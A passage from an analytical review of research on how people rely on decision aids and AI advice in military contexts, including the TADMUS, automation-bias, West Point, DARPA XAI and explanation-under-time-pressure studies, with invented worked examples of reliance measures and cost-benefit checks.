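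The difficulty became obvious when the aid made no difference to the number of warnings and radar illuminations. Several of the experts argued that these were poor measures, because both actions are provocative and a captain who has correctly judged an aircraft harmless may be right to hold off. Morrison and colleagues had also predicted that better-informed teams would take provocative actions later. The objection is sensible, but it means the aid could hardly fail on this measure, since more warnings would have counted as better compliance with the rules and fewer as better judgement. It seems fairest to draw no conclusion from the warnings and to rely on the defensive actions and the critical tracks, though teams scored well on critical tracks by agreeing with five experts.

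Agreement among raters only partly solves the problem. In the baseline tests, three raters ranked performances by number of errors almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.93 (1 is perfect). This supports their judgment of who did worst, but does not show that every act they counted was a mistake. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith later called adequate agreement on the team performance index a major challenge. They separated planning an action from carrying it out, because a team may discuss a warning well before anyone reports giving it. They also wrote more precise criteria and trained the raters to apply them. This should make scores more consistent, but raters can still all penalise a captain who had a good reason to depart from the rules.

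### What later designers kept

The evidence for the TADMUS aid is encouraging but limited. It comes from eight teams in a simulator, who had little time to learn the system and faced no real danger. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, describe the same study and conclude that significant work remains on designing such systems and training people to use them. Johnston and colleagues planned a further study comparing eight six-person teams that had both the aid and special training with eight that had neither. That study could show that the combination works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the display.

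Liebhaber and Feher report that experienced Navy personnel found the algorithm that assessed and ranked threats too simple. Basis for Assessment could therefore explain a crude judgement clearly and faithfully. Officers in the eight-team test had already asked for a way to override the system's priorities and assessments. The designers dropped Comparison to Norms from the revised version because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

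Liebhaber and Feher's 2002 guidelines kept the comprehensive list of evidence and the track's history. The recommendations they drew on also called for raw data so officers could check the system, a way to compare rival hypotheses, and base rates, which show how common an event is. Base rates might have been especially useful to the Patriot crews in Iraq, because there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles around them.

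The prototype could also have helped investigators, although its designers had other purposes. It kept a chronological list of alerts for each track, and instructors could replay and pause a scenario to discuss the team's actions. In the laboratory, the researchers recorded display use, control inputs and voice communications. Much of this information was missing for the senior officers on the Vincennes.

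None of these tests involved a learned model. With written rules, a programmer can label each cue as evidence for or against a threat and attach the relevant assumptions. A learned model may treat low speed as threatening in one combination of cues and harmless in another, and it contains no list of assumptions to display. Software could estimate which cues mattered, or a language model could write the columns of evidence for and against, but an officer would then have to judge whether the explanation reflected the model's actual reasoning as well as whether the aircraft was hostile. The TADMUS results do not show whether officers can do both in the time they have. Later experiments on explanations have studied this question with other people and tasks.

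## Target identification with advice: the public and West Point cadets

The TADMUS reports do not give figures for what officers did when the aid was wrong. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance when the aid will be wrong. In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpit automation built an aid that failed at moments they had chosen. Political scientists later used a similar method with a military task, in which people identify an aircraft and then receive a second opinion.

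### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also watched a map and gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that monitored the instruments, announced these events and recommended a response.

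Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew it could fail, and the researchers had told them the map and gauges were always right. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all six.

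Across all 100 events, the students with the aid got 88.67 right on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They did about as well as the aid itself, which was right 88 times. The published abstract reports that people without the aid did better, which is true for the events the aid missed but not for the full set. People can therefore show a good deal of automation bias and still perform better with the aid than without it. Missing a gauge in a simulator has no real consequences, but elsewhere the value of such an aid depends on how serious the errors are.

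Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots trained on computerised cockpits checked the automation more often and made fewer errors when they felt accountable for how they used it. However, the researchers' attempt to create that sense of accountability had no significant effect. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descending aircraft.

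### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults from each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. To do this, they had to compare the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail with a guide.

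Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave feedback on each answer. Ten rounds followed with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. The first five of these were easier, and in the harder ones the picture could completely hide one of the three features. After answering, respondents usually received advice and could then change their answer.

The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. These three factors produced eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, respondents received no advice and their first answer was final.

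Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The description of the adviser had a small effect. Calling the algorithm extensively tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points in the main regression. People with above-average trust in AI responded more strongly to the description than those who generally distrusted it, who paid it little attention. A human analyst described as well tested persuaded people most often. When the adviser was described as still in testing, people preferred the algorithm.

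Practice results also affected how often respondents changed their answers. Those who got every practice round right switched about 20% of the time when advised by a well-tested algorithm and 16% of the time when advised by one still in testing. Those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time with either algorithm. This is sensible, since someone who keeps getting the answer wrong has good reason to listen to an adviser.

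Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's response to AI advice varied with their background in AI, which they measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

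The curve is weaker evidence of bias than this suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The respondents were also barely better than chance at the task, with practice scores averaging 2.65 out of five when guessing would give 2.5. A person who is close to guessing loses little by following advice. Horowitz and Kahn's separate analysis of people with low practice scores is more useful. It covers cases in which advice led them either to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. Corrections made up around 50% of these cases among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most.

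### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture.

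| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate. The researchers therefore conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

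The bottom row of the table comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice as high as those in the second row, mainly because the regression includes only trials with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. The second row's rates, such as the 3.9%, are shares of all the analysed trials. The regression's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

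### Counting appropriate reliance

Even the regression includes some trials in which the advice could not have misled anyone, because the person had already given the same wrong answer. To measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need the cases in which the person and the aid disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describes measures of how far people rely on the AI and on themselves in such cases. They can be written as two fractions:

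Relative AI reliance = (trials in which the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the final answer was right) ÷ (all trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (trials in which the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the final answer was right) ÷ (all trials in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong)

Suppose an officer completes 100 trials with these invented results:

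| First answer | Advice | Trials | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The officer's relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. Advice raised the score from 65 right answers to 76. Always accepting the advice would have produced 70 right answers, with an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of zero. Always ignoring it would have left the score at 65, with an AI reliance of zero and a self-reliance of 100%, so a high value on one measure means little without the other.

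Wrong advice misled this officer four times. That is 4% of all trials, 13% of the 30 trials with wrong advice, and 20% of the 20 trials in which wrong advice contradicted the officer's correct answer. Only the last percentage measures how well the officer resisted bad advice.

The same arithmetic raises a problem with the West Point figures for rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes an analysis of cases where the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis has too many trials for that. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds should have had it. The analysis has 516 trials. For the public sample, the expected number is about 1,580, and the analysis has 1,592. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time.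 The analysis therefore appears to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI and the person disagreed.

The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answered "friendly", read that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. In the invented table, that method would count 55 rejections when the officer made only 10. If cadets were right first time in 77% of these rounds, as they were during practice, such agreement would account for about 38 of their 44 percentage points of rejected correct advice. For the public, at 52%, it would account for about 26 of 45. These estimates are rough, since people probably did worse under time pressure. They suggest that the two groups may have differed greatly in how often they turned down useful advice, despite their near-identical totals.

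The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is more reliable. Wrong advice can only mislead people who start with the right answer, and cadets probably started with it more often, so they had more chances to be misled.

### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches its students about military technology and decision-making, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on the AI background index. But in the regression that index had almost no relationship with following wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and public remained after adjusting for it. AI knowledge, at least as the index measured it, is therefore a less likely explanation. Military training in general or the kind of person West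 Point admits could still explain the gap.

The cadets also recognised far more of the aircraft in the practice rounds (77%, against 52% for the matched public), so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill or effort only crudely. Horowitz and Kahn had defended surveying the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect professionals to perform this task differently, an assumption that the West Point results make hard to defend.

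Another possible explanation is the three years between the surveys, during which many people used chatbots for the first time and saw them make mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But the experiment measures whether people accept an algorithm's advice, which could have changed even if their ability to recognise aircraft had not. In the public sample, agreement that AI is more accurate than humans exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement was ahead by 6.9 points. Testing civilian students in 2025 would have shown how much of this difference was due to the date.

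Another experiment in Skitka's NASA report gives better evidence that training can help. It compared three ways of briefing 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second that they must. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. The third group did significantly better than both of the others, but training made no difference to omission errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

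This makes it more plausible that training explains the West Point results, but it also shows that training has limits. Students who had just heard a warning about automation bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Telling people to verify every recommendation, a rule an armed force could easily write, was not significantly more effective than telling them that they could.

The West Point study could not measure omission errors, because respondents could correct an answer only if they received advice. The advice was a single sentence identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy, without explanation. Cadets are students, and most have not yet had to approve an attack or answer for one.

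The surveys also gave people little chance to become dependent on the aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Skitka's aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students, who also had a joystick task, followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. The surveys' advice was right only about half the time, and respondents had no other task. The 8.3% rate for cadets is therefore a poor guide to what a crew would do on a long watch with a system that is nearly always right.

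The cadets did respond strongly to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. (The paper's summary table puts their overall switching rate at 14%, so the ratio is safer to use than the levels.) Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made almost no difference. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of justified confidence, or trust that matches a system's real performance. Paying attention to testing is reasonable, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and cadets had no way to know that. An officer who reads a supplier's assurance about a targeting system may be in the same position, unless the assurance comes with test results for the conditions in which the officer will use the system.

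### Officers and serving personnel

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people much closer to command. He used a conjoint experiment to find out what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, the kind leaders make in a crisis. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, and the researcher compares their answers to estimate how much each feature matters. According to the abstract of his 2025 conference talk, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room*, he ran the experiment in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges.

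Lushenko found that officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. His earlier *Trust but verify* (2024), a wider discussion of military attitudes, similarly reported that service members' trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. But a conjoint experiment records what people say they would trust, which can differ from what they rely on. Skitka's students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

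*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a military targeting decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

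This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on when reliance rises or falls. Refusing a strike because a machine proposed it is algorithm aversion only if the machine's information deserved as much confidence as the officers'. If it was less reliable, the participants were right to hesitate. A group can also approve fewer of the software's strikes but still approve the wrong ones, so the two reliance fractions would be useful here too.

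The Israeli participants treated software and human advisers differently, but the cadets barely did. The stakes may be part of the reason, since the cadets were matching pictures of aircraft and the Israeli personnel were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians. The stakes are higher still in a real campaign, but so is the pressure to get through a list of targets, which is hard to reproduce in a survey.

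## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

The aircraft surveys gave people advice without reasons. The US military spent four years testing whether reasons help, with mixed results.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran its Explainable AI (XAI) programme from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of the software's many alerts to investigate. DARPA wanted explanations to show this analyst why the software had flagged a particular event, what the software's general strengths and weaknesses were, and how it would behave in future.

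DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tended to be the hardest to explain, and it funded eleven teams to reduce this trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features a person could recognise, and others used models with a more readable structure. Others experimented on a finished model from outside and built a simpler approximation of it. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

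The evaluation plan compared people using the same system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people using a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The teams measured satisfaction, task performance, trust and the user's understanding of how the system behaves, called a mental model. Measuring these separately was sensible because a user may like an explanation and still make the same decision.

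About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists the main lessons in his slides (Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to be useful, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes, so these lessons are better treated as hypotheses than as estimates.

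In one of Turek's examples, software checked medical images for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, and explained each result with similar images. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's output than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Being able to predict the output could help a hospital decide when to use the software, but it may not be enough for radiologists to diagnose patients correctly.

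*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a more encouraging result from pairing people with AI helpers in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Explanations improved both the players' mental models and their results. Players first did the task alone, then with the AI, and finally with the AI after seeing its explanations, so practice may account for part of the gain. However, the team found no significant improvement without explanations. The players could also choose when to use the AI. A military unit could teach that kind of judgement in training, when people have time to read explanations.

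### What each kind of explanation lets a user check

Suppose software labels a vehicle in a drone image as a mobile missile launcher. The invented examples below show what an officer might see.

| Kind of explanation | What the officer sees | What the officer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | The parts of the image that most affected the label | Whether the software used the vehicle or something irrelevant, such as the road | Whether the vehicle is a launcher |
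| Similar cases | Earlier images of confirmed launchers | Whether the vehicle resembles them | Whether it also resembles something missing from the collection |
| Contrast with the next-best option | The second choice was a fuel tanker, and the shape of the load made the difference | The shape of the load, if the image is clear enough | Whether it is something other than a launcher or a tanker |
| Confidence figure | 83% | Whether earlier labels with this figure were right about 83% of the time, if records exist | Whether this label is right |
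| Written rationale | A paragraph that cites the vehicle's shape and a report of launchers nearby | Whether the report exists and supports the claim | Whether the text left out contrary evidence |

Feature highlights are common in research, but they mainly describe how the software reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this rarely shows whether the answer is correct. Highlights that match the user's intuition can strengthen a belief that was already wrong, and when they don't match, the user may find it easier to explain the difference away. An obviously irrelevant highlight is more useful because it gives the officer a reason to distrust the label.

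*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user research in which explaining individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing confidence scores. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such studies and attributed them mainly to differences in how researchers evaluated explanations.

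### When checking is worth the delay

Why would somebody accept advice without reading the explanation next to it? Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. For a decision with a deadline, this idea can be written as an inequality. Checking is worthwhile when:

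p × d × L > c × t

Here p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would detect the error, L is the loss from acting on the wrong recommendation, t is the time the check takes, and c is the loss from each second of delay. The left side is the expected loss that the check avoids, and the right side is the loss from the delay it causes.

Suppose an air-defence officer uses software that is wrong in 5% of its recommendations to fire. Firing at a friendly aircraft loses 100 points. Each second of delay loses 1 point when the deadline is 10 seconds, because a real missile would be getting closer, but only 0.01 points when the deadline is 10 minutes. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

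| Deadline | Type of check | Time | Chance of detecting an error | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Read a written rationale | 6 seconds | 40% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 seconds | Look at one important cue | 1 second | 30% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | Redo the analysis | 300 seconds | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes | Check with the help of an explanation | 60 seconds | 80% | 4.0 | 0.6 |

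With ten seconds, reading the rationale has a negative net benefit, even though it detects more errors than glancing at one cue. With ten minutes, redoing the analysis has a net benefit of 1.5 points, and checking with the explanation has a net benefit of 3.4.

This comparison gives the condition under which an explanation helps. Let dE and tE be the detection chance and time for a check that uses the explanation, and dR and tR the same values for redoing the work. The explanation has to make checking better than accepting the advice blindly, so p × dE × L must exceed c × tE. It also has to beat redoing the task:

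p × dE × L − c × tE > p × dR × L − c × tR

Rearranging this gives:

c × (tR − tE) > p × L × (dR − dE)

The time saved must be worth more than the points lost to extra missed errors. In the 10-minute example, the explanation saves 240 seconds, worth 2.4 points, while the extra missed errors lose 0.5. If both methods detect the same share of errors, the right side is zero and the condition becomes tE < tR, which means that checking with the explanation must be quicker than redoing the task.

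By the same inequality, a better system may receive less scrutiny. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the one-second look would avoid an expected loss of 0.3 points but lose 1 point in time. By this calculation, an officer could reasonably stop looking, but would still risk an occasional disaster. The result also depends on the officer's own estimate of the loss, and an officer deciding whether to spend another minute checking has less to lose from a mistaken attack than the civilians who would die in it.

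The calculation so far leaves out the risk that checking leads the officer to reject correct advice. Suppose the quick look makes the officer reject 2% of correct recommendations to fire, and each missed missile also loses 100 points. This adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.9 points, which is more than the 1.5 points saved by catching errors, so a fast but unreliable check can be worse than no check.

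### Persuasive text and slower decisions

Language models make written rationales easy to produce, but a fluent paragraph takes time to read and may not make the answer easier to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such text on 320 people recruited online. Laura Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the tasks were civilian. Participants used a short table of facts to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount.

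All participants saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on the group. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44) and accounted for less than 1% of its variation. They did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03), but accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often they did so. People relied on the model significantly more with a neutral explanation than with a prediction alone. Explanations that used extreme persuasion had less effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

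Greater reliance on the AI did not improve scores, even though the AI was fairly accurate. In exploratory results that may explain this, people who received explanations followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. In the groups with persuasive text, 23% and 24% of participants did better than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that persuasion reduced accuracy.

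The extremely persuasive text slowed people down. The researchers started the clock only after the whole explanation was on the screen, so the recorded times leave out much of the reading time. In a combat centre, that time would count against the deadline.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, show more clearly how much time explanations add. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's message was effective praise for a student. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. Adding a written rationale to the AI's verdict increased the average time per message from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds for tutors, and from 6.9 to 11.9 seconds for lay people. A similar delay would use up almost half the time of an air-defence officer who had ten seconds to decide.

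The additional time did not significantly improve accuracy. Written rationales also increased over-reliance (p = 0.004). When the AI was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 75% of the time with a rationale and 66% with only the verdict. For lay people, the figures were 80% and 76%. These percentages exaggerate the AI's influence, because both groups got slightly more than half of cases of the same kind wrong without AI advice.

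In both experiments, the explanatory text mainly interpreted information that participants could already see. It could draw attention to a fact, but it gave them no independent evidence for checking the answer. A military system's explanation might do better if it linked to a recent photograph, though the officer would still need time to open the photograph and some reason to think it showed the right place.

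### A dashboard and a conversation

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining alerts from software that looked for cyberattacks on a drone's communications. A dashboard showed which data had affected each alert, what would have changed the verdict and how the model generally responded to different values. Users could also alter a value to see whether the verdict changed. In the conversational version, users asked questions and a language model summarised the same analyses in plain prose.

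The experiment divided 57 participants with some experience of AI equally into three groups: one used the dashboard, one used the conversation, and a control group received no explanation. Each person reviewed 20 alerts, and the software was right about 14 of them. The researchers made sure its confidence figures did not reveal which verdicts were correct. They recorded participants' answers before and after they used the assigned display.

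| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both displays improved accuracy, which counts in favour of explanations. However, someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The conversation group did barely better than that, and the dashboard group only four points better. Much of the benefit seems to have come from persuading people to accept the verdicts of software that was more accurate than they were.

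The fall in relative self-reliance is more worrying. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, participants who used the conversation kept their answer only 11% of the time on average, yet they rated the conversation as slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that smooth prose made the advice easier to accept without inspecting the data.

That may be right, but the evidence for a difference between the two displays is weak. The paper reports statistical tests across all three groups but none comparing the dashboard directly with the conversation. With 19 people in each group and the variation reported, the gap between 29% and 11% is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The drop from 57% without explanations to 11% with the conversation is much larger. Participants were reviewing incidents after the event, so the experiment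 doesn't show how either display would affect people's decisions when a drone is about to crash.

### Thirty seconds and a late result

To decide whether checking a recommendation is worthwhile, a user needs some idea of how often the system is wrong. Participants in the Army laboratory's experiment learned the correct answer after each case. Commanders may have to wait much longer to see a result, and several decisions may have contributed to it.

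Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval strategy game. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work. Each of the 26 participants played six games, defending their own aircraft carrier while attacking another. About once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds to choose, and the game continued while they thought.

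Following both advisers did not produce the best results. The defence adviser tended to launch several aircraft as soon as enemies arrived, but players scored better when they launched them later and more gradually. After a bad game, many players instead delayed their attacks the next time, although attack timing had less effect on the score. Players who had attacked early were much more likely to delay after a bad game than after a good one, and the previous result had a statistically significant effect on changes in attack timing (p = 0.002).

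Parakh and Feigh plausibly interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, but they inferred it from the players' moves and did not analyse what players said about their reasons. The study's best strategy was the one that scored highest in these games, so a player who delayed an attack to keep aircraft in reserve might have been making a reasonable guess.

Half of the participants also saw a confidence figure from each adviser, but the paper does not report whether the figure had any effect. It measured how strongly the software favoured the action it recommended. A poorly trained adviser could strongly favour a bad action, so players would have needed to compare the figure with past results before using it to judge the advice.

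This experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether explanations help under time pressure. It does show a difficulty that explaining one recommendation would not remove. A commander may understand why software proposed sending aircraft at 0900 and still be unable to tell, at the end of the day, whether that decision caused the defeat. If so, experience will not give the commander a good estimate of the system's error rate.

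### Answers that are easy to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. A person who sees only the AI's answer has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also marks a route, the person can follow it and look for a place where it crosses a wall.

Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but in harder ones, people who received explanations followed wrong answers less often than people who received only the AI's answer. This fits the condition derived earlier, because a harder maze takes longer to solve while a clearly marked route remains fairly quick to check. Over-reliance fell further when the researchers made explanations easier to understand. It also fell when they paid more for correct answers, which suggests that participants could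 check the AI's answers but did not always think it worth the effort.

DARPA's teams had reached a similar conclusion about task difficulty. The maze studies are stronger evidence because they varied the task's difficulty, the explanation's difficulty and the reward. Mazes are unusual, however, because anyone can check a route by eye.

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in other research. Their table lists 29 results from tasks such as predicting prices, answering trivia questions and treating sepsis. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence that explanations produced such a gain. In three of them the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanation.

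The close match between Fok and Weld's theory and the published results calls for some caution, because they had those results available when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Requiring a person with AI advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation that falls short of it could still prevent some serious mistakes. The theory is still useful because it predicts that designers will get better results by helping officers check a recommendation than by describing the model's calculations in more detail.

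An explanation seems able to make part of a military plan quick to check. A route planner could list every bridge on the route with its weight limit, and a staff officer could confirm that the unit's tanks are light enough to cross. A bridge that is too weak would rule out that route but not the others. The list would not show whether the enemy would attack the column or whether the commander should accept that risk, so the hardest judgement would be as difficult as before.

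### Making people commit or wait

If users don't choose to check a system's recommendations, designers can try to force them to, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The software might require users to answer before seeing its recommendation, or make them wait for the explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An armed force that chose an interface by asking officers which they preferred could therefore pick one with which they perform worse.

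On the cost-benefit account, waiting might work because someone who cannot act for the next 20 seconds loses nothing by using that time to check the recommendation. This is an advantage only if the decision can safely be delayed. In the 10-second example, a compulsory 20-second wait would amount to a decision not to fire. A designer could require the wait for a planned attack on a building but not for missile defence.

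Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice takes less time when they have already formed an opinion. It also gives a later reviewer a record of what they thought at that point. But it doesn't necessarily make them stick to a correct answer. People in the drone experiment committed to an answer before using the display, and those in the conversation group still abandoned most of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. Nguyen and colleagues propose a more specific requirement, that operators connect the AI's claim to a trend in the data before approving a countermeasure.

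None of these experiments gave people the same explanation under both a short and a long deadline. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit but gave no explanations. The claim that explanations lose value as the deadline approaches therefore rests mostly on the cost-benefit argument and on measured reading times. The claim is plausible, but the numbers above are invented and are not a sound basis for setting a real time limit.

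### How far lay participants can stand in for commanders

Most of this research involves people with no special knowledge of the task. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. The attempts to improve reliance, through explanations and other measures, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

Experiments with lay participants probably reveal some basic limits that also apply to commanders, who need time to read and get no new evidence from a paragraph that repeats what is on the screen. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. A trained officer may recognise a bad recommendation immediately, or may have staff who can check it while the officer deals with something else. The West Point cadets, for instance, resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Commanders also answer for the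 result, while participants in most experiments earn a few dollars and make choices that affect nobody else.

Experts do not always use advice better than lay people. In the tutoring experiment, the trained tutors followed wrong advice less often than the lay participants but rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. They averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 75% for the lay participants, and both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The tutors were much younger on average, so training was not the only difference between the groups.

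The tutors may also have scored lower because some of the messages were open to more than one reasonable judgement. Two senior tutors set the experiment's correct answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. The two had agreed substantially but not perfectly. A tutor who rejected the AI's advice on a disputable message might have made a mistake or might have had a different view of good teaching, but the score counts both as errors. Experienced officers could lose marks in the same way if researchers tested them on battle plans.

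## Scoring battle plans in the US Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force gave military personnel and software from private companies the same battle-planning problems in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial, it counted 97% of the best system's plans as viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote. Whether this means better decisions depends on the method for scoring a battle plan when several plans would work.

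### Screening and ranking

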